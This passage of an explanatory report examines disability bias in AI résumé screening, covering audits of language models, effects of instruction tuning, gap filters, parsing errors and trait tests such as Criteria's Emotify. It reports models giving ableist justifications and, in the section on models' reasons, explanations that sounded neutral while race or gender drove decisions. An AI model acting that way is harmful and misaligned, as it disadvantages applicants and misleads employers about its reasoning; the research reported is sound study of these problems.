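Each term on the right is the difference between A and B on that feature, multiplied by a weight that the regression estimates from the model's choices. For the 20 models trained the way commercial chatbots are, the weight on disability was −0.066. Reversing the logarithm gives e^−0.066, or about 0.936, so the models selected the disabled candidate about 6% less often than her otherwise identical rival. In 1,000 contests, she would win about 483 and lose about 517.

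An additional year of education had a weight of 0.122, so reporting a disability counted against a candidate about as much as having six months less schooling. A year of work experience had a weight of 0.522, so about seven weeks of extra experience would cancel the disability penalty. Having 14 months less experience counted against a candidate roughly nine times as much as reporting a disability, so Dempsey's employment gap may hurt her more than an open statement about her eyesight.

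The average effect of disclosing a disability was clearly negative, but some of the 20 models favoured disabled candidates. The penalty was larger in occupations where disabled workers are more common. It also rose to about 11% when neither candidate had any work experience, a condition that also removed the descriptions of their skills. The models gave the disability label more weight when they had less evidence of what a candidate could do.

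### Whether chatbot training causes it

Developers usually train a language model first on a vast quantity of text, which produces a base model that can continue a passage. They then train it on selected examples and human preferences, which produces an instruction-tuned model that follows requests and observes social norms. Wang and colleagues call this later stage alignment. They compared ten instruction-tuned models with their base versions to isolate its effect.

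In the base models, the weight on disability was −0.0345, a penalty of about 3%. Instruction tuning added another −0.0526, an increase of 152%, which brought the penalty to about 8%. (This is higher than 6% because it covers only models with a public base version.) Tuning also increased women's advantage by 396% and Black candidates' advantage by 413%.

Part of the 152% increase in the disability penalty may simply reflect that the tuned models choose less randomly, and so act more consistently on a leaning they already had. The base models chose almost at random, and qualifications explained practically none of their choices. Tuning made the models respond more strongly to nearly everything on the page, and the weights on education, experience, grades and skills rose by 235% to 352%. Measured in years of education, the disability penalty therefore fell, from about 1.6 years to 0.9. The larger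 absolute penalty still matters to applicants, because employers use the tuned models.

The effects for gender and race grew faster than the weight on any qualification. This suggests that during tuning the models learned something about women and Black candidates that they did not learn about disabled ones. The training data may explain why. Wang and colleagues examined 110,295 safety-related examples used to tune Olmo 3, the only model family in their study with fully public training data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The difference was greater among examples about how people regard or treat the group, where disability had 22% fewer examples than gender and 33% fewer than race. Among examples that argued for the group's equal standing, it had 34% fewer than gender and 40% fewer than race.

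The researchers also changed a single label on a candidate, for instance from no disability to a disability, and measured how far this moved the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate. They compared the base and tuned versions of the larger Olmo 3 model. By the last layer of the network, tuning had shifted the effect of being female by +0.267 and of being Black by +0.440, but the effect of being disabled by −0.083. Disability also had the least favourable shift in two other pairs of models.

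These findings are consistent with one another, but the internal measurements show only where in the network the difference appears, not what caused it. A stronger test would add more material about disability to the tuning data, retrain the model and see whether the penalty shrank. Wang and colleagues also suggest a conceptual reason: norms about race and gender centre on equal treatment, whereas disability law sometimes requires different treatment. Learning to disregard a label therefore does not teach a model what to do when the label calls for an accommodation.

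### The reasons models give

Some models' explanations have been openly biased. In the experiment by Glazko and colleagues, GPT-4 described the cerebral palsy version as having a "narrow research focus", although the research entries in the two CVs were identical. It described the autism version as weaker on leadership, although that CV had an extra leadership award. In one response that Kamruzzaman and Kim print, Mistral chose a designer who had answered "no" because this suggested that he "has built a career without needing accommodations". The ADA expressly forbids employers to reject a qualified applicant because of the need to make a reasonable accommodation.

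Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) systematically studied such language in *ABLEIST*. They asked six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, to write a conversation between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or software developer. The 47 candidate profiles varied in disability (blindness, cerebral palsy or autism), gender, nationality and caste. Each model wrote five conversations for each profile and job, for a total of 2,820. The researchers defined eight kinds of harm, such as portraying a candidate as helpless, as an inspiration or as a way to meet a diversity goal. After checking GPT-5's labels against their own, they used it to label most of the conversations.

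At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of conversations about a candidate with no stated identity. In one conversation, a manager wondered how a blind teacher could manage a classroom. In another, a manager imagined that an autistic developer might write "bug-free code", a flattering but equally unfounded assumption. When the disabled candidate was also a woman or a Dalit (a member of a caste that has historically faced severe discrimination in India), the conversations focused more on diversity and inspiration.

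The study did not measure whom the models would hire, and some of its categories are broad, so the 99.7% is not a rate of discrimination. One of the study's examples of harm is the remark that "with the right tools" disabled people can be as productive as anyone else, but a manager might say the same when approving Dempsey's screen magnification. The 43.3% rate for candidates with no stated identity also suggests that the labels are easy to trigger.

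Wording still matters, because a recruiter may read only the model's summary. A model can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that five models estimated salaries about 1% to 3% higher for the male version of a résumé, but recommended jobs of only slightly different seniority to men and women. An employer that checks only whom its system shortlists could miss a biased summary. Ordinary content filters would not catch it either. Widely used tools for detecting toxic language flagged none of the conversations Phutane and colleagues collected.

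Disability may also have affected a decision even if the model's explanation doesn't mention it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) studied race and gender, and examined 63 résumés on which a model's decision changed when only the candidate's apparent race or gender did. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender, and the reasons they gave sounded neutral.

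### Models compared with recruiters

Human recruiters may penalize disabled applicants much more than models do. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, combined the results of nearly all recent field experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to real employers. They found that disabled applicants fared at least as badly as applicants from visible ethnic minorities. Wang and colleagues use a figure from this work as their human benchmark, which is that disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. If that figure and the models' 6% measured the same thing, replacing recruiters with language models would remove most of the penalty.

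The field experiments and the model tests measure slightly different things. Employers could ignore every application and were considering someone they might have to employ, while the models had to pick one of two résumés, a choice that had no consequences. Employers may also have been reacting to how they expected a disability to affect productivity, though IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* describes it as uncertain how far such expectations explain the human penalty.

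The 41% may also overstate the bias of the recruiters whom software is replacing. For *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (2018), Ameri, Schur and colleagues applied for 6,016 US accounting jobs. They chose accounting because the disabilities in the test were unlikely to affect the work. One third of the cover letters mentioned a spinal cord injury, one third Asperger's syndrome and one third no disability. Applicants who disclosed a disability received 26% fewer expressions of interest. In the working-paper version, Ameri and colleagues report that the gap was concentrated among private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the ADA does not cover. Large employers are the heaviest users of AI in HR, so it is probably fairest to compare a model with a recruiter at a large company, whose bias may be well below the average.

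The same experiment is less encouraging for someone with Dempsey's nine years of experience. Among experienced applicants, those with a disability were 34% less likely to get a response than those without one, according to Rutgers, where some of the researchers were based.

Even if a model is fairer than the typical recruiter, its errors can be harder for applicants to avoid. Wang and colleagues point out that human discrimination is concentrated among a minority of employers, whereas many employers can use the same model. Suppose Dempsey applies for ten jobs and has a 20% chance of an interview at each. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject her is about 11%. If all ten use one model that gives her the same result every time, the chance is 80%, even though the expected number of interviews is two in both cases.

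That is an extreme case, since employers have different jobs, prompts and cutoffs. The finding that models vary in how they treat disability also weakens the argument somewhat, because an applicant who does badly with one may do better with another. A shared model is also easier to correct than thousands of recruiters, because a vendor can fix it for every customer at once. The concern is greatest where a single vendor dominates an industry and outsiders cannot test for the penalty.

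Recruiters were already using ChatGPT to rank résumés when Glazko and colleagues tested it, but none of the four audits tested a complete screening system, which would also include a parser, the employer's own rules, a cutoff and perhaps a recruiter. Any of these could enlarge a 6% penalty or make it irrelevant. Real résumés also rarely include a block of text stating the applicant's race, gender and disability, and a model might handle such a conspicuous label more carefully than a passing mention of a low-vision association. An applicant rejected at this stage loses a job only if the interview would have led to an offer. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) makes this point about field experiments, and it applies equally to models.

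Audits also go out of date quickly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models released over three years and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. The disability penalty could change just as much, for better or worse.

### Telling the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Glazko and colleagues tried this with a custom GPT, a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions but no further training. Their instructions described a reviewer who understands disabled people's experience, knows they are underrepresented at work and advocates equitable hiring. The table shows how many times out of ten each version of the longer CV came first.

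| Disability named in the longer CV | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 5 | 10 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 60 | 15 | 37 |

The overall improvement is large but uneven. Only the gains for deafness and unspecified disability were statistically significant on their own, and there was no gain for depression. Glazko and colleagues write that they would be "dismayed" if readers concluded that the instructions had solved the problem.

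The experiment also does not show why the instructions helped. The CV that mentioned disability was always the stronger one, so a model would put it first whether it had learned to read the honours correctly or now favoured any mention of disability. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have needed some pairs in which the disabled candidate was the weaker one.

Later work on race and gender gives more reason for caution. Karvonen and Marks wrote four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder about the law to a detailed set of fairness principles. In a simple test without employer details, these kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2% in the four open models they tried. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, gaps of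 up to 12% appeared, favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Asking three leading commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates, as a selective employer might.

Other wordings have also failed. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), an instruction that disavowed affirmative action led Google's Gemma model to reject every applicant, which removed the gap between groups but made the screening useless to employers and applicants. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested whether 18 models became fairer when they had to justify their choices. The disparity between groups rose slightly on average, from 0.063 to 0.072 when models scored and shortlisted candidates, and the effect varied by model.

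These three studies did not test disability, so they cannot show that a carefully written disability instruction would fail. But developers have worked harder on race and gender bias than on disability bias, and simple instructions were unreliable even against those biases. To rely on such an instruction, the insurer needs to test it inside its full prompt, with the actual job description, company text and cutoff.

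Karvonen and Marks had more success by altering the model itself. They found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished, for example, Black from White candidates, and shifted the activity for every candidate to the midpoint between the two. This kept the gaps below 2.5% in the realistic tests, with little loss of general ability in most models. The method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer using a hosted commercial model does not have. It may also be harder to apply to disability, because GPT-4 treated blindness and autism very differently, which suggests there may be no single pattern to remove.

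## Employment gaps and other unusual work histories

An applicant can leave a disability off a résumé, but time away from work shows in the dates. Carol Dempsey could delete her volunteer work at the low-vision association, and her résumé would still show a 14-month gap between two jobs. Such a gap is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a disability even when the résumé doesn't mention one. The proxy is imprecise. People also stop work to raise children, care for a parent or follow a spouse to a military posting, so a penalty for gaps also hurts many people who are not disabled.

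### How an unusual history loses points

A fixed gap filter is the harshest mechanism because no other qualification can make up for the gap. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) reports on an early 2020 survey by Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture of more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. In the survey, 48% said their recruiting software filtered out applicants for middle-skills jobs (roughly, jobs that need training but not a four-year degree) if they had a gap of more than six months. Fuller told the Harvard Gazette (2021) that half of US companies had such a filter.

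The survey supports a lower figure, because the question about gaps went only to employers that used software to rank or filter applicants. About 63% of employers had recruiting software, 94% of those used it to rank or filter middle-skills applicants, and 48% of those filtered on gaps. That is about 28% of all the employers in the survey. The figure for the United States, where more employers had the software, would be 34% if the last two percentages also hold there. The data are nearly seven years old, and newer polls are less specific. In a Resume Genius poll, 19% of hiring managers said that AI screened people out under rules set by humans, but they may or may not have had gap rules in mind.

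A filter acts on the dates a parser extracts, so a parsing error can create a gap or lengthen one. Suppose Dempsey's résumé gives only years, with one job ending in 2024 and the next starting in 2025. The true gap could be from a few days to almost two years. A program that reads every missing month as January will record a 12-month gap, while one that assumes jobs end in December and begin in January will record no gap. A parser that reads straight across a two-column page may also attach one job's dates to another.

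*JobHop v2* (2026), a dataset of career histories that language models extracted from résumés, shows how much interpretation it takes to read employment dates. Its scoring program has to recognise month names in English, Dutch and French and convert words like "present" into a date. It also gives partial credit for dates that are nearly right. That makes sense for research on careers, but a screening filter has a sharp cutoff. If it rejects gaps longer than six months, a one-month error can make it reject an applicant whose gap was exactly six months.

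A model trained on past hires can penalise a gap even if its developers remove the gap from the data. If an applicant started her first job ten years and two months ago and has nine years' experience, the 14-month gap can be calculated from those two figures. Models have also relied on less obvious substitutes. *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) mentions a 2018 report of a hiring tool that disadvantaged women by picking up gendered words in résumés, such as "women's".

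A language model may assume a plausible reason for an unexplained gap, such as outdated skills or trouble keeping a job. It can also draw unfavourable conclusions from a career change. *Thought Branches* (2025) measured how individual sentences in a model's reasoning affected its decision to interview applicants for an IT job. Sentences describing an applicant as too senior were among those that most strongly increased the chance of rejection. Sentences about anything unrelated to IT also lowered an applicant's chances, even a harmless one about speaking two languages. A model screening a nurse who has retrained as a data analyst could easily make both kinds of remark.

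Applicants get higher similarity scores when their wording matches the job description. Fuller gave the Harvard Gazette the example of veterans, whose skills can go unnoticed because the military and civilian employers describe them differently. Self-employed people have a similar problem. If Dempsey had spent a year freelancing as "Owner, Dempsey Analytics", the word "owner" would do little to raise her score for a data analyst's job, even though the work was the same.

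The table shows how these mechanisms might affect six common kinds of history.

| History | What the software may record | How the applicant may lose points |
|---|---|---|
| Medical leave | Months without an employer | A gap filter rejects her, or a model credits her with less experience |
| Caregiving | The same blank months, or "full-time parent" as a job title | A gap filter rejects her, or the title matches no vacancy |
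| Self-employment | "Owner" or "consultant", with many short projects | The title scores low on similarity, and the projects look like frequent job changes |
| Part-time work | Four years by the dates, but two years of full-time hours | A rule requiring continuous full-time work treats those years as a gap |
| Foreign credentials | A degree or licence that is not on the form's list | The applicant fails an eligibility question |
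| Career change | Recent job titles from another field | A model treats the old career as irrelevant, or the applicant as too senior |

Several of these histories can result from a disability. In a follow-up to *Hidden Workers*, Fuller, Raman and Hintermann list health challenges, caregiving and partial retirement among the reasons people work part-time. One penalty can also lead to another. *Gender and Careers in Platform-Mediated Work* (2025), a study of online freelancers, describes platforms whose algorithms make mothers less visible to clients after a break for caregiving. With fewer clients, they have less recent work to list when they later apply for an ordinary job.

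The ADA does not protect people merely for having an unusual history. A parent who stayed at home with healthy children cannot use the Act to challenge a gap filter, though she might have a sex discrimination claim. The Act may protect someone who cared for a disabled relative, since it forbids employers to reject a qualified person because of a relative's known disability. But if the filter detected only blank months, the employer could reply that it did not know about the disability.

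### A filter with an impact ratio of 0.80

Suppose 1,000 qualified people, 100 of them disabled, apply to the insurer, and its gap filter rejects 30% of the disabled applicants and 12% of the others. The pass rates are then 70% and 88%, so the impact ratio is 70 ÷ 88, or about 0.80.

That ratio looks borderline under the "four-fifths rule" in the Uniform Guidelines, by which agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The unrounded ratio is 0.795, so whether the filter passes depends on rounding. But the Guidelines never covered disability, and the disparity looks much worse in the rejection rates, because the filter rejects disabled applicants at two and a half times the rate of everyone else. If a later test had the same ratio and worked independently of the filter, the combined ratio would be about 0.63.

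The insurer would probably not notice. The filter rejects 30 disabled people and 108 others, so nearly four-fifths of the people it rejects are not disabled. The insurer also doesn't usually know which applicants are disabled, so it could not calculate the ratio from its ordinary records.

The ratio also doesn't determine whether the filter is lawful, which depends largely on whether a gap predicts how well someone will do this particular job. The insurer has a practical reason to find out too, since the filter in this example rejected 138 qualified applicants.

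### Whether gaps predict performance

Economists have studied employers' reactions to employment gaps much more than workers' performance after them. For *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2012) sent fictitious résumés to real job postings in 100 US cities. Callbacks fell the longer an applicant had been unemployed, with most of the drop in the first eight months. J-PAL cautions in its summary of the study, *Dependence Duration and Labor Market Conditions*, that the findings apply mainly to young people with little experience.

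Other experiments have produced conflicting results about when the penalty begins. Equitable Growth's *How readily can we get the long-term unemployed back to work?* reports that economist Rand Ghayad found considerable discrimination against the long-term unemployed, but that a later experiment partly contradicted his work. In *Whom Do Employers Want?*, Farber, Herbst and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict by also varying applicants' ages. They found fewer callbacks for people out of work for 52 weeks than for those with shorter spells, but could not explain why the earlier results differed.

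A Swedish experiment by Eriksson and Rooth is the most relevant to Dempsey because it separated current from past unemployment. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Do Employers Care About Potential Employees’ Long-term Unemployment Spells?*, nine months of current unemployment cut callbacks by about 20% for low- and mid-skill jobs but had no effect for high-skill ones. Long past spells did not matter to employers. Dempsey's gap is in the past, she is working again, and she is applying for a skilled job. If American recruiters behave like these Swedish employers, they would disregard her gap, and a filter that checks her whole career for gaps would be stricter than the recruiters it replaces.

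None of these experiments can show whether employers are right, because fictitious applicants never start work. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *BiasLab* that they know of no published study that directly establishes whether people with gaps perform as well as others once hired. Executives who had hired "hidden workers" told Fuller and colleagues that these employees outperformed their peers on measures including productivity and attendance. This is weak evidence about gaps, because the executives were judging their own hiring decisions and "hidden workers" also include veterans, refugees and people without standard qualifications.

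An employer that has always filtered out applicants with gaps cannot tell from its own records whether gaps predict job performance, because it has hired none of those applicants. The insurer could suspend the filter for several rounds of hiring, give every applicant the same short exercise in querying a database, and later compare the performance of new analysts with and without gaps. It would need to check that disabled recruits had the equipment they needed, because a slow start caused by missing screen-magnification software could otherwise look like an effect of time away from work.

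### What models say about gaps and how they score them

Guey and colleagues asked ten language models to respond to the claim that candidates with an employment gap perform as well on the job as those without one, and to the opposite claim. Each model responded to both claims, 30 times each in 12 languages. They converted the answers to a scale from −2 to +2, on which positive numbers favour candidates with gaps. All ten averages were positive, from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 1.78 for GPT-5.2.

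Some of the answers were inconsistent with each other, which weakens any reassurance they give employers that a language model will not penalise gaps. On average, Qwen3-235B slightly disagreed that people with gaps perform as well as others, but disagreed much more firmly that they do not perform as well. The second claim is the negation of the first, so the wording must have influenced the answers.

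Scoring résumés also differs from answering a general question about gaps, which encourages a socially acceptable answer and requires no choice between people. In screening, the model is told to find the best candidates, and a gap can lower a score simply by leaving the applicant with fewer years of experience, which counted heavily in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. A model can therefore endorse candidates with gaps in general and still rank Dempsey 240th.

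A model's explanations also don't reliably show what influenced its decision, as Karvonen and Marks found for race and gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one feature. They looked for features that changed decisions but that the models' reasoning seldom cited as a justification. Employment gaps are not on their list of hidden influences in hiring, but gaps could still have influenced decisions, because the method discards any feature that a model often cites.

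The better test is a matched-pair audit, in which researchers change only the gap and compare the scores, but researchers have run few of these. Veldanda and colleagues took 334 résumés from IT, teaching and construction and added a sentence saying the applicant had spent the past two years on maternity or paternity leave. They asked three models whether each résumé suited its job category. Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, was significantly less likely to accept suitable women who mentioned maternity leave, while GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard showed no significant bias on this point.

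The bias disappeared when the models summarised the résumés and then judged the summaries, even though many summaries still mentioned the leave. This suggests an employer could change how a gap affects the result just by rearranging the steps. All three models are obsolete, though, and current ones may treat gaps differently.

More recently, Shatakshi Bhatnagar, a business student at the University of Illinois, and her classmates tested how a language model treats unexplained gaps. They wrote 20 job descriptions and five résumés for each, including one with a gap of one or two years. *MSBA research examines bias in AI résumé screening* (Moone, 2026) reports that the model clearly penalised the gaps, while changes in tone and in the prestige of universities and employers had no significant effect. The sample was small, and Moone does not give the size of the penalty.

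These two audits suggest that at least some models penalize employment gaps, but neither tested a gap for medical treatment. An audit of Dempsey's case should also separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the experience lost during it. Researchers could start the first job 14 months earlier in the version with the gap, so that both versions show nine years of work.

### The same qualifications in a different format

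Two résumés with the same facts can get different results because of their wording and layout. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each. They wrote each candidate's résumé in five forms: ordinary bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and text with the kinds of errors software makes when extracting it from a file. An automatic check removed versions that had lost required facts or gained new skills.

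Six small open models then scored each résumé separately. Chen and Xiao compared the scores in pairs and measured how often the stronger candidate scored higher, which they call validity, and how often changing the format changed the result, which they call the flip rate.

| System | Stronger candidate scored higher | Result changed with the format |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 78.1% | 29.6% |
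| Mistral (7B) | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| BM25, a keyword method | 48.8% | 4.0% |

Changing the format altered between 28.5% and 45.6% of results across the six models. The keyword method was much steadier, partly because most of the key phrases stayed the same in every version, but it was worse at identifying the stronger candidate. An employer that tested only for stability could therefore choose a system that consistently gives wrong results.

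The flip rates include changes from a tie to a slight preference, which may not mean much for the fifth of pairs in which the candidates were equally qualified. A flip can also correct a mistake. But the experiment changed the format of both résumés in a pair in the same way. In real hiring, one applicant's file may be garbled while her rivals' are clean, which could put her at a greater disadvantage than the experiment suggests. The models tested were much smaller than today's leading ones, which may flip less often.

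When Chen and Xiao broke down the results for one model, Qwen2.5, by type of change, extraction errors altered the most results (47.2%) and extra wordiness the fewest (25.2%). Extraction errors could affect disabled applicants disproportionately. For example, someone who writes with a screen reader may not notice that a template has put her dates in a separate text box, and may send a file that looks normal to a sighted recruiter but that a parser scrambles.

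### A matching system that ignores dates

Software can also rank applicants without using employment continuity. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025) studies a recruitment company whose matching tool does not extract employment dates or durations. Without that data, a filter cannot reject applicants for gaps, and a trained model cannot calculate gaps by subtracting dates. The tool also ignores the names of employers and schools, so it does not favor applicants from well-known universities over those from unfamiliar foreign ones. A varied career can help an applicant, because each extra job adds skills that might match the vacancy.

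Brännström and colleagues found no way that the tool itself would penalise irregular careers. They based this finding about the tool's design on interviews with two recruiters and a developer, not on hiring results. After the tool produces its list, recruiters and the client company still see the candidates' histories and can reject someone for a gap. The tool also raises or lowers scores according to how far the candidate lives from the employer, a rule the researchers recommended reconsidering.

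If the insurer used this tool, which leaves out dates, Dempsey's nine years of writing queries would count the same as someone else's six months. Many employers would find that unacceptable for a senior post. They could instead add up the time spent using each skill and ignore the breaks in between, which would give Dempsey full credit for her nine years without penalising the 14 months a second time.

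### When recency is a fair requirement

Employers have two main arguments for considering gaps. One is that people with more recent experience have better skills, which employers in the *Hidden Workers* survey tended to believe. The other is that several employers may have already met and rejected an applicant who has been searching for a long time, perhaps for good reasons that the résumé doesn't show. Consistent with the second argument, Kroft and colleagues found that the length of unemployment mattered less where jobs were scarce and many capable people were out of work.

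The second argument does not apply to someone who was not looking for work. No employer turned Dempsey down during her 14 months of treatment, so the length of her gap is not evidence of how other employers judged her. A filter cannot distinguish her from someone who was repeatedly rejected over 14 months.

The first argument is stronger, but it justifies asking how recently someone has used a skill, not whether she has ever stopped using it. Some jobs require recent practice. Airline pilots must have made a certain number of recent take-offs and landings, and a programmer who last worked before a major change in tools may need time to catch up. An employer's case for requiring recent practice is strongest when the skill fades quickly, the job requires it from the first day, and neither a short test nor brief retraining would be enough.

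The insurer could therefore defend a rule requiring database work within the past three years much more easily than a rule against gaps of more than six months. Dempsey meets the first rule but not the second. If she were still on leave, the insurer would have more reason to wonder whether her skills were current, but a one-hour exercise in writing queries would be better evidence than the dates. For all applicants, Fuller and colleagues similarly recommend setting the software to look for the skills a job needs instead of excluding people for gaps or missing degrees.

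## Timed games, personality tests and emotion tests

A one-hour exercise in writing queries tests applicants on part of the job itself. Many employers instead buy tests of general traits, such as memory, conscientiousness or emotional intelligence, that the vendor considers useful in many jobs. These tests cost little to give to thousands of people, and they can show ability that a sparse or irregular résumé does not. But employers who use them are predicting job performance from how fast applicants tap a screen or how they describe themselves, and a disability can make that prediction wrong.

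### From answers to a cutoff

In a personality questionnaire, the applicant rates statements such as "I stay calm under pressure", or picks which of two statements describes her better. The scoring program gives each answer points on a trait and adds them up. A game can record much more, including how long each response took and what the player did after a mistake. A formula combines these measurements into one score, using weights that the vendor sets by hand or estimates by machine learning. In *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment*, Leutner, Codreanu and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to score a game-based test of cognitive ability, with data from 11,574 completed tests. Some of the researchers worked for HireVue, which sells such tests. The scores had a correlation of 0.5 with an established measure, so the two shared about a quarter of their variation.

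The vendor then compares the applicant's score with the scores of a norm group, meaning people who took the test earlier. Suppose the insurer's chart test has 30 questions and a 20-minute limit, and the norm group averaged 21 correct answers with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 5. If scores follow a bell curve, 27 correct answers put an applicant at about the 88th percentile, and 16 put her at about the 16th. With a cutoff at the 40th percentile, the software passes her with 27 correct answers and rejects her with 16.

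Suppose a test gives applicants 20 minutes for 30 questions, and a typical sighted applicant needs 40 seconds per question, just enough to finish. Carol Dempsey needs another 25 seconds per question to pan across the magnified chart, so she would reach only 18 questions. If she answered nine out of ten correctly, she would get 16 right and fail. With the same accuracy on all 30 questions, she would get 27 right.

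In games that measure reaction time, a tremor, a sedating medicine or a switch used in place of a mouse can delay every response. In questionnaires, the problem is usually the content of the questions. Someone with a history of depression may disagree that she is always full of energy, and an autistic applicant may report a preference for working alone. Both answers may be accurate and still have little to do with how well the applicant can do a task such as building a forecast.

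Some applicants never get a score because they cannot complete the test. In *Disqualified by Disability*, 17 disabled participants tried up to eight simulated hiring tests on commercial practice sites, and nine of them had at least one test they could not complete.

### Two legal objections

A disabled applicant can argue that a trait test screened her out, but she has to connect her low score to her disability. The employer can try to justify the test by the needs of the job. Dempsey would make this argument about the chart test, and an untimed version of it might settle the dispute.

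She can also argue that the test is a medical examination, which the ADA bans before a job offer. Extra time does not answer this objection, because she is objecting to the kind of test. The employer also cannot defend a medical examination at this stage by showing that it predicts performance.

The EEOC generally counts psychological tests as medical examinations if their purpose is to identify a mental disorder, but not if they measure traits such as honesty, preferences and habits. The best-known case on this distinction is the Seventh Circuit's *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005). Rent-A-Center required employees who wanted a promotion to take nine tests, according to *ADA and Medical Examinations* (2006). The tests included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), as Mondaq (2005) reports. Psychologists use the MMPI to help diagnose mental disorders.

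Three brothers who worked for Rent-A-Center sued. Both sides agreed to treat the tests as if the company had given them before a job offer, because the brothers were seeking new positions. The company argued that it had scored the MMPI for vocational purposes, not clinical ones, and the trial court held in 2004 that this use was not a medical examination.

The appeals court disagreed. It accepted that an employer may want to know whether someone works well in groups, but the MMPI also scores people for depression, paranoia and mania, and high scores on some scales can contribute to a diagnosis, according to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR. The judges reasoned that using the test probably kept people with mental disorders from being promoted, however the company scored it. But the court upheld the dismissal of the brothers' ADA claim over the promotions themselves, according to the Civil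 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

*Karraker* binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In 2008, a writer for the Michigan Technology Law Review described the Seventh and Eighth Circuits as split over such tests and thought the Seventh was right. The case was also relatively easy in one respect, because the employer had used a clinical test, the MMPI. A test that a vendor wrote for employers is harder to classify if it resembles a clinical one.

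### The complaint against Criteria

That question is central to a complaint that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) and its Northern California affiliate filed on October 6, 2026. They asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate the testing company Criteria Corporation, focusing on its emotional intelligence test, Emotify.

Emotify takes 20 minutes and has three parts, according to Criteria's help page *Emotify*. In Matching Faces, the applicant has three seconds to decide whether a face matches a word for an emotion, and she does this 30 times. In the other parts, she predicts how people will feel in everyday situations and chooses the best way to manage an emotion. The employer receives a percentile for the whole test and a score for each part. Criteria recommends Emotify especially for managers, sales and customer service, but calls it "appropriate for any role".

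The ACLU alleges that Emotify "closely mirrors clinical diagnostic tests for autism" and related conditions. It argues that, under the ADA and California's employment discrimination law, the test may screen out qualified autistic people and is probably a disability-related inquiry or a medical examination. The ACLU words many of its allegations cautiously, and its announcement gives no figures on how autistic applicants score. The complaint also covers Criteria's cognitive tests, personality tests and video products.

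The announcement does not name the diagnostic tests, but Matching Faces resembles the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which autism researchers have used since 1997. In that test, people look at photographs of the area around the eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person pictured is thinking or feeling. Autistic people score lower on average, though many do as well as anyone else. Both tests involve matching an expression to a word, but in Matching Faces people see the whole face, judge only whether one word fits, and work under the three-second limit.

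The resemblance to a full autism assessment is weaker. Clinicians do not diagnose autism from the Eyes Test alone. In the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, a standard diagnostic tool, a trained examiner observes how someone communicates and interacts during a series of activities. Emotify has no examiner and produces no autism score. Criteria could use these differences to distinguish Emotify from the MMPI. The ACLU could reply that the judges in *Karraker* also considered whom a test was likely to exclude.

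An invented example shows why one objection could succeed without the other. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 applicants are autistic, and that an employer rejects everyone in Emotify's lowest band. If that band contains 12 of the autistic applicants and 87 of the others, the test rejects 40% of autistic applicants and 9% of everyone else, which is strong evidence of screening out. But only 12 of the 99 people in the band are autistic, so a low score is weak evidence that a particular person is autistic. A court might therefore not be persuaded that the test identifies a disability, but would probably be persuaded that it excludes disabled people.

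Criteria does not appear to have replied publicly to the complaint. In an earlier technical brief, *Emotify* (2020), the company explains that it based the test on a model of emotional intelligence that the psychologists Mayer and Salovey proposed in 1997. To support the test, it cites research linking this ability to performance among supervisors, hospitality staff, healthcare workers and others, and reports that scores on the three parts correlate with established tests of understanding and managing emotions.

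Criteria's own evidence about behaviour at work is thin. In a sample of 931 people, Emotify scores had a correlation of −0.19 with agreement that "I experience a lot of conflict with people at work", so they accounted for less than 4% of the variation in the answers. The answers were self-reports, not supervisors' ratings or sales figures. Criteria refers readers to customer case studies for more. An employer hiring call-centre staff might build a defence from the wider research, but the insurer would struggle to do so for a data analyst.

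In another validation study, Criteria compared scores on the part of Emotify about managing emotions with scores on the stress section of the Depression, Anxiety and Stress Scale, a mental health questionnaire. The correlation was −0.13, far too weak to infer one applicant's state of mind from a score, but a lawyer might cite the comparison as a sign that Emotify measures something medical.

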